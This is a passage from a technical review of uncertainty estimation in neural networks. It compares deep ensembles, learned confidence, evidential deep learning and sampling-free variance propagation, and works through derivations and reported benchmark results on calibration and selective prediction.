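But separate networks can also share an error. In the experiment with digits and letters, the ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. They had all learned from the same digits, which made them prone to the same mistake.

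*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) reports a case in which shared errors made an ensemble less reliable than dropout. The networks predicted how far one point on a steel bumper beam would move during a simulated collision. This is a regression task, so the output is a quantity instead of a class, and the uncertainty is a band around the prediction. Chavare ran 90 simulations with different sheet thicknesses, trained the networks on 85 and tested them on the other five. For both methods, the band extended two standard deviations on either side of the average prediction. A well-calibrated band of this width should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

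| | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions combined | 50 passes through one network | 10 networks |
| Average prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Average width of the band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |
| Time steps with the true value inside the band | 100% | 42.2% |

The ensemble was more accurate but badly overconfident. In two of the five test runs, its band contained the true value at only 5% and 6% of the time steps. Nine of the ten networks had learned almost the same solution and were wrong in the same direction, so their predictions differed by much less than their shared error. Coverage was about 65% in the other three runs, mainly because the tenth network had trained poorly and its different predictions widened the band.

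The result is a clear example of shared error, but it is weak evidence for preferring dropout in general. The study covers one component, one measured point and five test runs. Each run has 101 time steps, but errors at neighbouring steps are closely related, so the runs don't provide hundreds of independent tests. Three of the five runs also have a listed sheet thickness above the 2.6 mm limit that the paper gives for its simulations, so it is unclear how closely they resembled the training data. Coverage of 100% doesn't show that the dropout band was well calibrated either, because a band that is too wide would also reach 100%.

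The ensemble in this study was also simpler than the original method. Chavare's networks predicted only a displacement, so the band came entirely from the differences between them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend that each network in a regression ensemble also predict its own variance, and found in a small test that using only the spread between networks gave worse uncertainty estimates. Adding the predicted variances would have widened Chavare's band, but the study doesn't show whether it would then have included the shared error.

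## Why learned-confidence and evidential networks give low certainty values

Learned confidence and evidential deep learning give low certainty values because the values do not come from the softmax function and the loss includes a penalty. The developer chooses the weight of that penalty, λ, which can move the certainty values across most of the range from 0 to 1.

### Learned confidence step by step

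DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, added a second output to an ordinary classifier. This output is a single number computed from the same features as the class scores, and a sigmoid function converts it to a certainty value, c, between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax certainty, which cannot fall below 1/K, c can come close to 0.

Training data contain the true class of each image but no label for how certain the network should be. DeVries and Taylor solved this by mixing part of the true label into the prediction during training. If the network gives the true class a probability of p, the mixed probability is:

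p′ = c × p + (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − p)

The prediction stays the same when c = 1 and is replaced by the correct answer when c = 0. DeVries and Taylor compare this to an exam in which students can take hints for a small deduction in marks. A sensible student takes hints only for questions they would probably get wrong, so the number of hints indicates their confidence. When the network is in use, there are no labels to provide hints, and c serves as the confidence estimate.

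The loss for one training example has two parts:

loss = −log(1 − c(1 − p)) − λ log c

The first part is the cross-entropy loss of the mixed prediction, which falls as c falls. The second part penalizes the hint and rises as c falls. Without this penalty, the loss would be lowest at c = 0 for every image, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) calls the degenerate solution.

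For a fixed p, the loss is lowest where its slope with respect to c is zero:

(1 − p) / (1 − c(1 − p)) = λ / c

Solving for c gives:

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p))

If this exceeds 1, the best c is 1. The next table shows the best c for several values of p and λ.

| Probability of the true class (p) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
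| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 0.5, the same classifier could therefore give the same image a certainty value of 0.18 or 1, depending only on λ, the weight of the penalty for hints. With a rejection threshold of 0.5, a system would reject every image with p below 0.82 if λ = 0.1. If λ = 1, it would reject nothing, because the best c never falls below 0.5.

### Averaging over labels the network cannot see

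The derivation treats p as known, but p depends on the true class, which the network is not given. The network therefore has to give the same c to all images it cannot tell apart, whatever their labels.

Suppose the network gives each image in a group of such images a probability of 0.9 for class A and 0.1 for class B, and 90% of them belong to A. With λ = 0.1, the best c would be 0.91 for the A images and 0.10 for the B images. If all the images must share one value, the average loss is lowest at c = 0.42. This is closer to the best value for the B images, even though they make up only a tenth of the group, because their loss rises steeply as c approaches 1.

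In this example, softmax certainty would be perfectly calibrated, at 0.9 for predictions that are correct 90% of the time, while learned confidence for the same predictions is 0.42. Henne and colleagues observed the same underconfidence in their benchmark. Setting λ = 0.5 would raise learned confidence to 0.89 in this example, so the underconfidence isn't inevitable.

Hints also affect how well the network learns to classify. When c is low, the mixed prediction is already close to the label, so raising p reduces the loss by less. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the loss falls only a tenth as fast with rising p as the ordinary cross-entropy loss. DeVries and Taylor found that some networks relied on the hints instead of learning complicated boundaries between classes, so they gave hints for only half of the examples in each training step. If the penalty for low c still applies to every example,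 this has the same effect on c as doubling λ.

### How the budget adjusts λ

DeVries and Taylor varied λ during training because, in their first attempts, c often drifted to 1 for all images as training progressed, which made it useless. The formula probably explains this drift, since the best c is 1 once p reaches 1/(1 + λ), and training pushes p towards 1 on most images.

They therefore introduced a budget, β, for the hint penalty −log c. After each update of the weights, they increase λ if the penalty is above β, to discourage hints, and reduce λ if it is below. They set β to 0.3 in their main experiments. If the average penalty stays at 0.3, the geometric mean of the certainty values on the training images is e^(−0.3), or about 0.74.

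A fixed budget forces some values to be low. If 90% of the training images have c = 1, the other 10% need an average penalty of 3 to use up the budget, which corresponds to c = 0.05. If 40% of the images share the penalty, c = 0.47 is enough. DeVries and Taylor saw this effect with artificial two-dimensional data, where the lowest certainty values rose as they added noise while keeping β at 0.3.

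Even when a network classifies all its training images correctly, the penalty must reach the budget β, so training lowers c on easy images. DeVries and Taylor observed this with large networks and small datasets, and they countered it by cropping, flipping and partly masking the training images to keep some of them difficult.

They chose β = 0.3 because it put the best threshold near 0.5, which they considered intuitive for users. Raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 made little difference to how well c identified unfamiliar images, although the corresponding geometric mean falls from 0.90 to 0.37. This is good evidence that the budget mainly changes the scale of the values, at least for unfamiliar images.

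Henne and colleagues do not report λ or β for their benchmark. They describe the hint penalty as having "a certain weighting factor" and do not mention a budget. Their low certainty values for learned confidence therefore come from one unreported setting, and the same method could give noticeably higher values with a different setting.

### Evidence, expected probability and K/S

Evidential deep learning keeps one output per class. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) replaced the softmax function with one that never gives negative values, such as ReLU, which leaves positive scores unchanged and turns negative scores into zero. They interpret the result e_k as evidence, the amount of support for class k that the network detects in the image.

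Adding 1 to each amount of evidence gives the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and two scores follow from them:

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α_1 + … + α_K

expected probability of class k = α_k / S

uncertainty = K / S

Without evidence, every α_k is 1 and the distribution is uniform over all sets of class probabilities. Each class then has an expected probability of 1/K, and the uncertainty K/S is 1. As evidence accumulates, the distribution concentrates around the expected probabilities and K/S approaches 0.

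The table applies these formulas to four images with ten classes. The last column shows what the softmax function would give for the same outputs.

| Evidence | Expected probability of the top class | K/S | 1 − K/S | Softmax certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 for one class | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9996 |
| 10 for each of two classes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
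| 80 for one class | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.89 | nearly 1 |

The formulas alone explain much of the difference from softmax. Softmax exponentiates the logits, while the evidential formula computes expected probability directly from the evidence. With ten classes, the top class needs a logit lead of 4.4 to reach a probability of 0.9 under softmax, but evidence of 80 under the evidential formula.

The two evidential scores can also disagree about which image is more certain. If one image has 10 units of evidence for a single class and a second has 10 units for each of two classes, the expected probability is lower for the second image (0.37 against 0.55), but 1 − K/S is higher (0.67 against 0.50). This happens because K/S depends on the total evidence, not on how it is divided between classes. A system with a threshold of 0.6 on 1 − K/S would accept the second image, even though the network has no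 basis for choosing between the two classes.

It is unclear which of the scores Henne and colleagues used. They say the values cover the whole range, which suggests 1 − K/S, since expected probability cannot go below 0.1 with ten classes. This is weak evidence, though, because an expected probability of exactly 0.1 would still fall into the lowest interval of their calibration plot. Sensoy and colleagues don't settle the question, because they used K/S when rejecting predictions and entropy when comparing their method with others.

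### Why training keeps the evidence low

A network could still reach high certainty values by producing large amounts of evidence. Whether it does depends on the loss, so the method's caution is partly a design choice. Sensoy and colleagues tried three losses and chose the squared difference between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. They rejected the other two, which use logarithms, partly because these produced "excessively high belief masses", meaning too much certainty.

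With the squared loss, additional evidence for the correct class soon reduces the loss by little. An image with evidence of 80 for the correct class has a loss of about 0.013, so further evidence can reduce the loss by at most that amount.

The loss also penalises evidence for wrong classes. The penalty measures how far the Dirichlet distribution is from the uniform one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sensoy and colleagues remove the evidence for the true class before calculating it, so correct evidence is not penalised. The weight of the penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten rounds of training, which gives the network time to learn before the penalty pushes its evidence towards zero.

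At full weight, this penalty is severe. With ten classes, 10 units of evidence for the correct class lower the loss by 0.72 compared with no evidence, while 10 units for a wrong class raise it by 5.5. For a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, assigning 10 units to one class therefore lowers the average loss only if that class is correct for at least 88% of the images.

When 90% of a group's predictions are correct and all evidence is on the predicted class, the average loss is lowest at about 4 units of evidence. The expected probability is then 0.36 and 1 − K/S is 0.29. As with learned confidence, these values are far below the group's accuracy of 0.9.

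The effect is strongest for noisy images, where the label is hard to predict from the image. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) similarly argues that the classical method "hinders the learning of evidence" for samples with high data uncertainty. As a result, K/S, which is meant to measure missing knowledge, is also high for images that are merely ambiguous.

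Henne and colleagues give the squared loss without the penalty, so it is unclear whether they used the penalty. This matters because the squared loss alone does not favour low evidence. For the same group of images, this loss would be lowest with unlimited evidence and an expected probability of 0.9.

The function that produces the evidence makes a difference too. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) presents evidential deep learning with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and with one of the logarithmic losses that Sensoy and colleagues had rejected. Other versions use an exponential function. For raw outputs of 10 for one class and 0 for the other nine, the three functions give very different results:

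| Function | Evidence for the top class | Evidence for each other class | Expected probability | K/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Softplus | 10 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Exponential | 22,026 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |

A network trained with a different function would also learn different raw outputs, so the differences may be smaller in practice. But anyone who describes evidential networks as cautious needs to specify the version.

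### The criticism of evidential uncertainty

Several researchers asked whether K/S and similar scores measure missing knowledge at all, because the scores depend on settings. If they did, uncertainty should be high with little training data, fall as data are added, and eventually disappear.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that training on labels cannot produce this behaviour. Labels show how often each class occurs, so a suitable loss can reward correct class probabilities. But the training data contain no target for how uncertain the network should be about those probabilities, and so none for the Dirichlet distribution. If the loss is only an average over that distribution, it is lowest when the distribution is concentrated on a single point, however few examples the network has seen. A penalty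 for moving away from the uniform distribution prevents this, but the weight of the penalty then determines how much uncertainty remains.

They proved versions of both claims and illustrated them with simulated coin tosses. The next table shows the average uncertainty about a fair coin, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (no knowledge).

| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
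|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Without a penalty, ten tosses are enough for complete certainty. The uncertainty after 10,000 tosses with a penalty weight of 10 is the same as after 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1. A reader who saw only the value 6.5 could not tell how much data produced it.

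The simulation may make the problem look smaller than it is. Its results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ, as one would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset. In evidential training the penalty applies to each example, so it grows with the data, and Bengs and colleagues point out that its influence does not fade. They concede that their theorems leave room for intermediate weights that might work. A developer could also reduce λ as the dataset grows, but the developer would still be setting the uncertainty, rather than the network learning it.

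In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) calculated what a sufficiently flexible network would learn from several evidential losses, given unlimited data. For the logarithmic losses, their result implies that the total evidence is 1/λ for every image of the kind seen in training. With ten classes, K/S would therefore be the same for all of these images: 0.91 with λ = 1, 0.5 with λ = 0.1 and 0.09 with λ = 0.01. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

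This result doesn't carry over exactly to the original method, because the analysis penalizes all evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempt evidence for the true class. For an image whose class is never in doubt, their loss keeps falling as the evidence grows, so K/S could approach 0. The exemption weakens the claim that λ fixes one value for every image, but K/S still doesn't measure how much data the network has seen.

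In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extended the criticism to regression and count prediction. They found that the distributions learned by evidential methods do not match the reference distribution that a faithful method should reproduce. They also surveyed 16 methods, which use four different measures of model uncertainty. Only one consistently uses the same measure in its penalty and its reported uncertainty.

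### Replies and repairs

The case for evidential methods rests mainly on their practical results. In a test like the one by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, Sensoy and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on letters. The evidential network's predictions had much higher entropy than those of Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. But a method that gives low certainty values to everything would also do well on a test with only unfamiliar images, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the network detected that the letters were unfamiliar. Better evidence is that accuracy on MNIST rose towards 100% as Sensoy and colleagues rejected more of the uncertain predictions, which requires the scores to distinguish errors from correct answers.

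The critics accept part of this defence. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they tend to receive higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues regard evidential methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs that succeed despite estimating uncertainty poorly. Both positions are compatible with using K/S to rank predictions, but neither supports using a fixed threshold such as 0.5 without first checking on labelled data how many errors it rejects.

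Another possible defence is based on subjective logic, the theory behind the method. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) explains that this theory extends ordinary probability with an explicit way to express "I don't know". K/S could then be an amount of uncommitted belief rather than a statistical spread, so it would not need to match the critics' reference distribution. This would not answer the practical objection that two developers with different values of λ would get different amounts of uncommitted belief from the same data.

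The fixes proposed by Shen and colleagues and by Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki estimate uncertainty from the differences between several networks. Shen and colleagues train networks on different random samples of the data (the bootstrap), then train one evidential network to imitate the group. Training takes more computation, but the final network still needs only one pass. They report better results than existing evidential methods on tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

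Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, do without evidential training. They train an ordinary ensemble with the cross-entropy loss and find the Dirichlet distribution that best matches the averages and variances of its softmax outputs. If a class has an average probability of m with variance v across the networks, the matching total S is:

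S = m(1 − m) / v − 1

For an average of 0.8, a variance of 0.01 gives S = 15 and a variance of 0.04 gives S = 3, so more disagreement between the networks lowers S. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report that this method worked as well as or better than evidential training when they rejected uncertain predictions. However, it needs several passes per image, so it loses the main advantage of evidential networks.

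With many classes and little data, an evidential network whose penalty started at too high a weight produced ever more evidence for all classes equally. The expected probabilities became uniform, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The usual measure of calibration error was still very low, because the network had very low certainty values and was almost always wrong. Gradually increasing the penalty's weight prevented this collapse.

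### A confidence output that collapsed in a brain-tumour study

Trained certainty values can also become nearly constant, which makes them uninformative. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) reports this in a system designed to classify brain scans as one of three tumour types or "no tumour" and pass uncertain cases to a radiologist. An early version had a second output, trained alongside the classifier to match a confidence target. Within a few rounds of training, this output gave nearly the same value for every image, whether the prediction was correct or not.

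Sharma gives no figures for this failure and does not specify the target, so the second output may have differed from DeVries and Taylor's. The outcome resembles the drift to c = 1 that DeVries and Taylor saw before they introduced the budget. A plausible cause is that nearly all training predictions were correct, so a constant high value was already close to most targets. Sharma says that Sensoy and colleagues documented the same collapse, but they described a different problem, overconfident softmax values.

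Sharma then switched to Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes and used the entropy of the averaged probabilities as the score. In the final study, Sharma trained two kinds of network five times each and tested them on 1,112 images. Both were about 96% accurate. When the system deferred the 5% of images with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. For one of the networks, a vision transformer, the roughly 56 deferred images included about 21 errors and 34 correct predictions. The RER fell from almost 4% to about 2%, and the RAR fell from 96% to 93%.

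These results show that dropout entropy was useful on these scans, but they are not a controlled comparison with the confidence output. Sharma tested that output only in an early version of the project, whose data split put near-identical images in both the training and test sets, and did not test it again after correcting the split for the final study. The data also lack patient identifiers, so scans of the same patient may still appear in both sets and make the entropy look more reliable than it would be for new patients.

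The final networks were also slightly too cautious, even though they used ordinary softmax outputs. Sharma attributes this to label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the true class slightly below 1 during training. Rescaling the raw scores of a single pass by one constant, fitted on separate images, reduced the average gap between certainty and accuracy from about 7 percentage points to 2. The study does not report how many errors this single-pass softmax certainty would have caught at the same deferral rate, so it leaves open whether the 20 dropout passes were necessary.

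## Single-pass approximations of sampling

Unlike learned confidence and evidential deep learning, some sampling-free methods keep the ordinary class scores and approximate, in one pass, the average of many random passes. Comparing these methods with the sampling they approximate is a way to test whether using a single pass makes a method cautious. If it did, they would give lower certainty values than sampling.

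### Variance propagation layer by layer

Variance propagation gives every weight and every unit's output a mean and a variance, and calculates how both change from layer to layer, instead of drawing random weights for each pass.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Suppose a weight has mean μ_w and variance v_w, and its input has mean μ_x and variance v_x. If the two vary independently, their product has:

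mean = μ_w × μ_x

variance = v_w μ_x² + μ_w² v_x + v_w v_x

The first term of the variance comes from the uncertain weight, the second from the uncertain input, and the third from both together. For example, a weight with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75 and an input with mean 2 and variance 1 give a product with mean 1 and variance 3 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 4. The layer adds the means and variances of all its products, along with those of a constant called the bias.

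The next step is the activation function, such as ReLU, which is not a straight line and so has no equally simple rule. The usual shortcut is to linearise it, which means replacing the function g with its tangent at the mean input μ. For an input variance of v, this gives:

mean = g(μ)

variance = g′(μ)² × v

On a straight line, deviations above and below the mean cancel out, so the mean output is the output for the mean input, whatever the input's variance. Variance doesn't affect the mean in a linear layer either. If every step follows these rules, then even though the variance is passed along too, the mean class scores are identical to those of the mean network, an ordinary network with each weight fixed at its mean.

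The next table shows what the shortcut loses with ReLU by comparing it with the exact result for a normally distributed input. The first row continues the example above, and the second changes the weight's mean to −0.5.

| Input to ReLU | Linearised output | Exact output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, variance 4 | Mean 1, variance 4 | Mean 1.40, variance 2.21 |
| Mean −1, variance 4 | Mean 0, variance 0 | Mean 0.40, variance 0.68 |

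In the second row, the linearised rule treats the unit as certainly off, although it would be on in about 31% of random passes. The rule overstates the variance in one case and sets it to zero in the other, so it does not consistently raise or lower certainty values.

At the end of the network, each class score has a mean and a variance. The system can draw many sets of scores from this distribution, apply softmax to each set and average the probabilities. These draws cost little because the network itself runs only once. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, use a formula instead. With two classes whose scores differ by m on average, with variance v, the averaged probability of the first class is approximately:

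1 / (1 + e^(−a)), where a = m / √(1 + πv/8)

If the first class leads by 2, its probability is 0.88 without variance and 0.78 with a variance of 4. More variance lowers the certainty value, but only towards 0.5. As with sampling, the value cannot fall below 1/K, so variance propagation cannot produce the values near zero that learned confidence can.

### An approximation that was less cautious than sampling

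*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to Monte Carlo dropout, where the variance comes from switched-off units instead of uncertain weights. If a unit has output *a* and dropout switches it off with probability *p*, this introduces a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*a*², which the later layers carry to the network's output.

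The calculation worked well in small networks. It was exact for a network with a single dropout layer near the output. On a dataset of Boston house prices, it came closer to the standard deviation from 10,000 dropout passes than an estimate from 500 passes did.

The results were different for a large network that assigned every pixel of a street scene to one of 11 classes. Postels and colleagues compared their calculation with 50 dropout passes. Both methods marked similar regions as uncertain, mainly the edges of objects, but the calculated uncertainty was much smaller. The average absolute difference between the two variances was 93.7% of the average sampled variance. If the calculated variance was lower at every pixel, its average was only about 6% of the sampled average.

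A system that rejects pixels whose variance exceeds a limit chosen for dropout would be less cautious after switching to the faster calculation, because it would accept far more pixels.

Postels and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlations between units. Tracking how every pair of units varies together takes memory that grows with the square of the number of units, which is too much for images, so they tracked only each unit's own variance. Suppose the next layer adds up ten units, each with a variance of 1. The sum has a variance of 10 if the units vary independently, but 100 if they all depend on the same dropped unit and rise and fall together. In the street-scene network, the last dropout layer was far from the output, so this error could build up over many layers. Ignoring correlations can also overstate the variance, because units that move in opposite directions partly cancel.

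The approximation preserved the ranking of pixels by uncertainty much better than the scale of the uncertainty values. When Postels and colleagues sorted pixels by uncertainty, the error rate rose in a similar way for the approximation and for sampling. The approximation could therefore still be useful for rejecting predictions, but only with its own threshold.

*The Benefit of the Doubt* (Qendro, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar approximation for small devices. It works with convolutional networks already trained with dropout and draws random numbers only before the final softmax. They report that it can cut computing time and energy use by a factor of 8 to 28. In a test of recognising activities such as walking and cycling from motion sensors, it was correct 94.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% for 30 dropout passes and 91.5% for the ordinary network.

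It is odd for an approximation to be two percentage points more accurate than the method it approximates. One possible reason is that Qendro and colleagues also used the standard deviation of the training data as input uncertainty, which ordinary dropout does not include. The higher accuracy is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the method reproduces dropout faithfully.

### Extending the method to transformers

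Transformers are harder to handle because of their attention layers, which calculate how much each part of the input should contribute to every other part, then combine the parts accordingly. These contributions depend on products of uncertain quantities, passed through a softmax. Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by calculating the contributions from the means alone and treating them as certain, so only the content being combined has a variance. Their method, which later work calls Streamlining, therefore ignores uncertainty about which parts of the input matter.

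The method also linearises the activation functions, and has a faster version that ignores correlations. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full version takes on the order of a trillion operations, compared with a million for the faster one.

*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) argues that linearisation is the main weakness of Streamlining, because it keeps the mean scores equal to those of the mean network. Its alternative, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), lets the variance change the mean inside the network. CVP applies to networks trained with IVON, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight using about as much computation as ordinary training.

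CVP replaces the linearised activation rule with the mean and variance for a normally distributed input, as in the right-hand column of the ReLU table. It also has a new rule for normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts the average output of a group of units from each one and divides by their standard deviation. Streamlining calculates the square of this standard deviation, s², from the mean outputs alone. CVP uses its expected value, which for D units is:

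expected s² = s² of the means + (1 − 1/D) × average variance of the units

The second term accounts for random variation, which spreads the outputs further apart than their means. For example, if four units have means of 1, −1, 1 and −1 and a variance of 4 each, the means alone give s² = 1, so Streamlining divides by 1 and leaves the means unchanged. The expected value of s² is 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4, so CVP divides by 2 and shrinks the means to 0.5 and −0.5. Uncertain signals therefore become weaker in the following layers, which can change the final scores and even the predicted class.

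CVP still ignores correlations and treats attention as Streamlining does, so errors build up with depth. To correct these errors, Wieczorek and colleagues multiply the variance by a scaling factor before activation functions and normalisation layers. They fit these factors on separate labelled data by minimising the cross-entropy loss, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

Although the method uses a single pass, that pass takes about two to three times as long as an ordinary one and needs roughly twice the memory.

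### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Wieczorek and colleagues tested CVP with the convolutional network ResNet-50 on ImageNet and with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared it with the mean network, Streamlining, averages over two and four random sets of weights, and temperature scaling, which divides the mean network's raw scores by one fitted constant.

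The tables show two measures of how well each method supports rejection. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is lower when selective risk is lower across all levels of coverage. Coverage at 1% risk is the largest share of predictions the system can accept while keeping selective risk at or below 1%. Calibration error is the average gap between certainty and accuracy, in percentage points. Time is relative to one random pass.

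**ImageNet, ResNet-50**

| Method | Time | Accuracy | AURC | Coverage at 1% risk | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 1.0 | 77.2% | 6.26 | 23.7% | 3.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 6.28 | 23.5% | 1.34 |
| 2 samples | 2.0 | 76.4% | 6.69 | 22.2% | 1.18 |
| 4 samples | 4.0 | 76.9% | 6.49 | 23.0% | 1.60 |
| Streamlining | 2.6 | 77.2% | 6.28 | 23.3% | 1.43 |
| CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 6.18 | 23.8% | 1.40 |

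**CIFAR-100, vision transformer**

| Method | Time | Accuracy | AURC | Coverage at 1% risk | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 0.9 | 87.2% | 2.42 | 52.8% | 4.64 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2% | 2.46 | 51.9% | 2.80 |
| 2 samples | 2.0 | 87.0% | 2.47 | 54.2% | 2.69 |
| 4 samples | 4.0 | 87.5% | 2.32 | 56.0% | 1.99 |
| Streamlining | 2.3 | 87.2% | 2.48 | 51.3% | 3.01 |
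| CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 2.16 | 56.9% | 1.91 |

On ImageNet, CVP accepts only 0.1 percentage points more images than the mean network at 1% risk, which is less than the standard error of either figure, and it takes almost three times as long. Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error with almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-100, CVP accepts about four percentage points more images than the mean network at the same risk, or roughly 400 of the 10,000 test images. Its improvement over using four samples is within the margin of error for coverage but clearer for AURC.

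Averaging the predictions of two samples is less accurate than using the mean network on both datasets. Each random set of weights adds noise to the prediction, and averaging only two of them removes little of it. Taking a few samples can therefore use more computing time and give less accurate predictions than taking none.

CVP's advantage at strict risk limits is larger in some tests that combine images and text. In one, where the network ViLT answers questions about photographs, CVP accepts 10.8% of the answers at 0.5% risk, compared with 2.4% for the mean network and 2.6% for Streamlining. Sampling four times accepts 10.5% and has a lower calibration error, 2.06 compared with CVP's 3.69.

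Streamlining sometimes improved on the mean network. With a small transformer on CIFAR-10, it raised coverage at 1% risk from 26.6% to 28.9%, the same coverage as CVP. Averaged over six tests, however, CVP's new rules made a difference. Replacing only CVP's normalisation rule with Streamlining's lowered coverage at 0.5% risk from 19.1% to 16.3%. Giving Streamlining separate scaling factors for each layer raised its coverage only from 15.4% to 15.6%.

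### Comparison with larger numbers of samples

The tables in the CVP paper stop at four samples, while the 2020 benchmark used 100 dropout passes. Going from two to four samples still lowered AURC from 6.69 to 6.49 on ImageNet and from 2.47 to 2.32 on CIFAR-100. More samples would probably narrow the gap, but these figures can't show whether they would close it.

Wieczorek and colleagues report that CVP estimates uncertainty about as accurately as sampling with a fraction of the computation. They also claim a better trade-off between computation and reliability, with a few exceptions in calibration. This supports using CVP when time is short, but is weaker support for replacing 50 or 100 sampling passes in a system that has time for them.

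The paper tests the normalisation rule on its own with many samples. With artificial inputs and 4,000 samples, the calculated means and variances closely matched the sampled ones. With real signals from trained transformers and 200 samples, the rule was more accurate than Streamlining's. According to the main text, Streamlining underestimates the variance, but according to a caption in the appendix, it overestimates it. The formulas support the caption, because Streamlining divides by a smaller number.

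### Whether these methods are cautious

The paper doesn't give the distribution of CVP's certainty values, but the calibration error limits how cautious they can be on average. This error is the average gap between certainty and accuracy over groups of predictions, so the average certainty can't differ from the accuracy by more than the error. On ImageNet, where CVP is correct 77.5% of the time, its average certainty must be between about 0.76 and 0.79. On CIFAR-100, where it is correct 88.1% of the time, its average certainty must be between 0.86 and 0.90.

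These values are not markedly low, even though the method is sampling-free. The street-scene approximation by Postels and colleagues underestimated uncertainty. Together, these results are good evidence that a single pass does not make a method cautious.

The fitted scaling factor for the final scores was above 100 in one image-and-text test and below 0.1 in another. These values suggest that the propagated variance has no reliable scale until it is fitted to labelled data. They do not measure the error in the original variances, because the factors in different layers interact.

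### ZigZag and Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping

*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) avoids sampling without trying to reproduce its results. It gives the network a second input for a possible answer. During training, this input is sometimes blank and sometimes contains the true answer, and the network must predict the true answer either way. After training, the network first makes a prediction with the second input blank, then runs again with that prediction as the second input. The distance between the two outputs is the uncertainty score.

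A wrong first answer should form an unfamiliar combination with the image and disturb the second prediction. The training loss doesn't guarantee this, because a network could satisfy the second part of its task by copying the answer it receives. It would then copy wrong answers too, and the distance between the two predictions would be zero. The evidence is therefore experimental. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 validation images, the correlation between this distance and the actual loss was above 0.9.

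ZigZag needs two passes, so it is not sampling-free in the single-pass sense, although Durasov and colleagues call it sampling-free. The next table shows how well ZigZag and several other methods concentrate false predictions among the most uncertain ones, with higher scores being better. Durasov and colleagues call this score a measure of calibration, but it depends only on how the predictions rank by uncertainty.

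| Method | Passes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 1 | 0.712 | 0.884 | 0.80 |
| Variance propagation | 1 | 0.731 | 0.715 | 0.69 |
| Evidential deep learning | 1 | 0.955 | 0.596 | 0.76 |
| ZigZag | 2 | 0.961 | 0.897 | 0.82 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 | 0.932 | 0.889 | 0.78 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.958 | 0.911 | 0.84 |

ZigZag performs almost as well as a five-network ensemble with less than half as many passes. An ensemble of two networks, which needs as many passes as ZigZag, scored 0.81 on ImageNet, so ZigZag's advantage over it was small there. The variance propagation method in the table, from Postels and colleagues, did worse than an ordinary network on two of the three datasets. This casts doubt on how well the approximation preserves the order of predictions in other networks.

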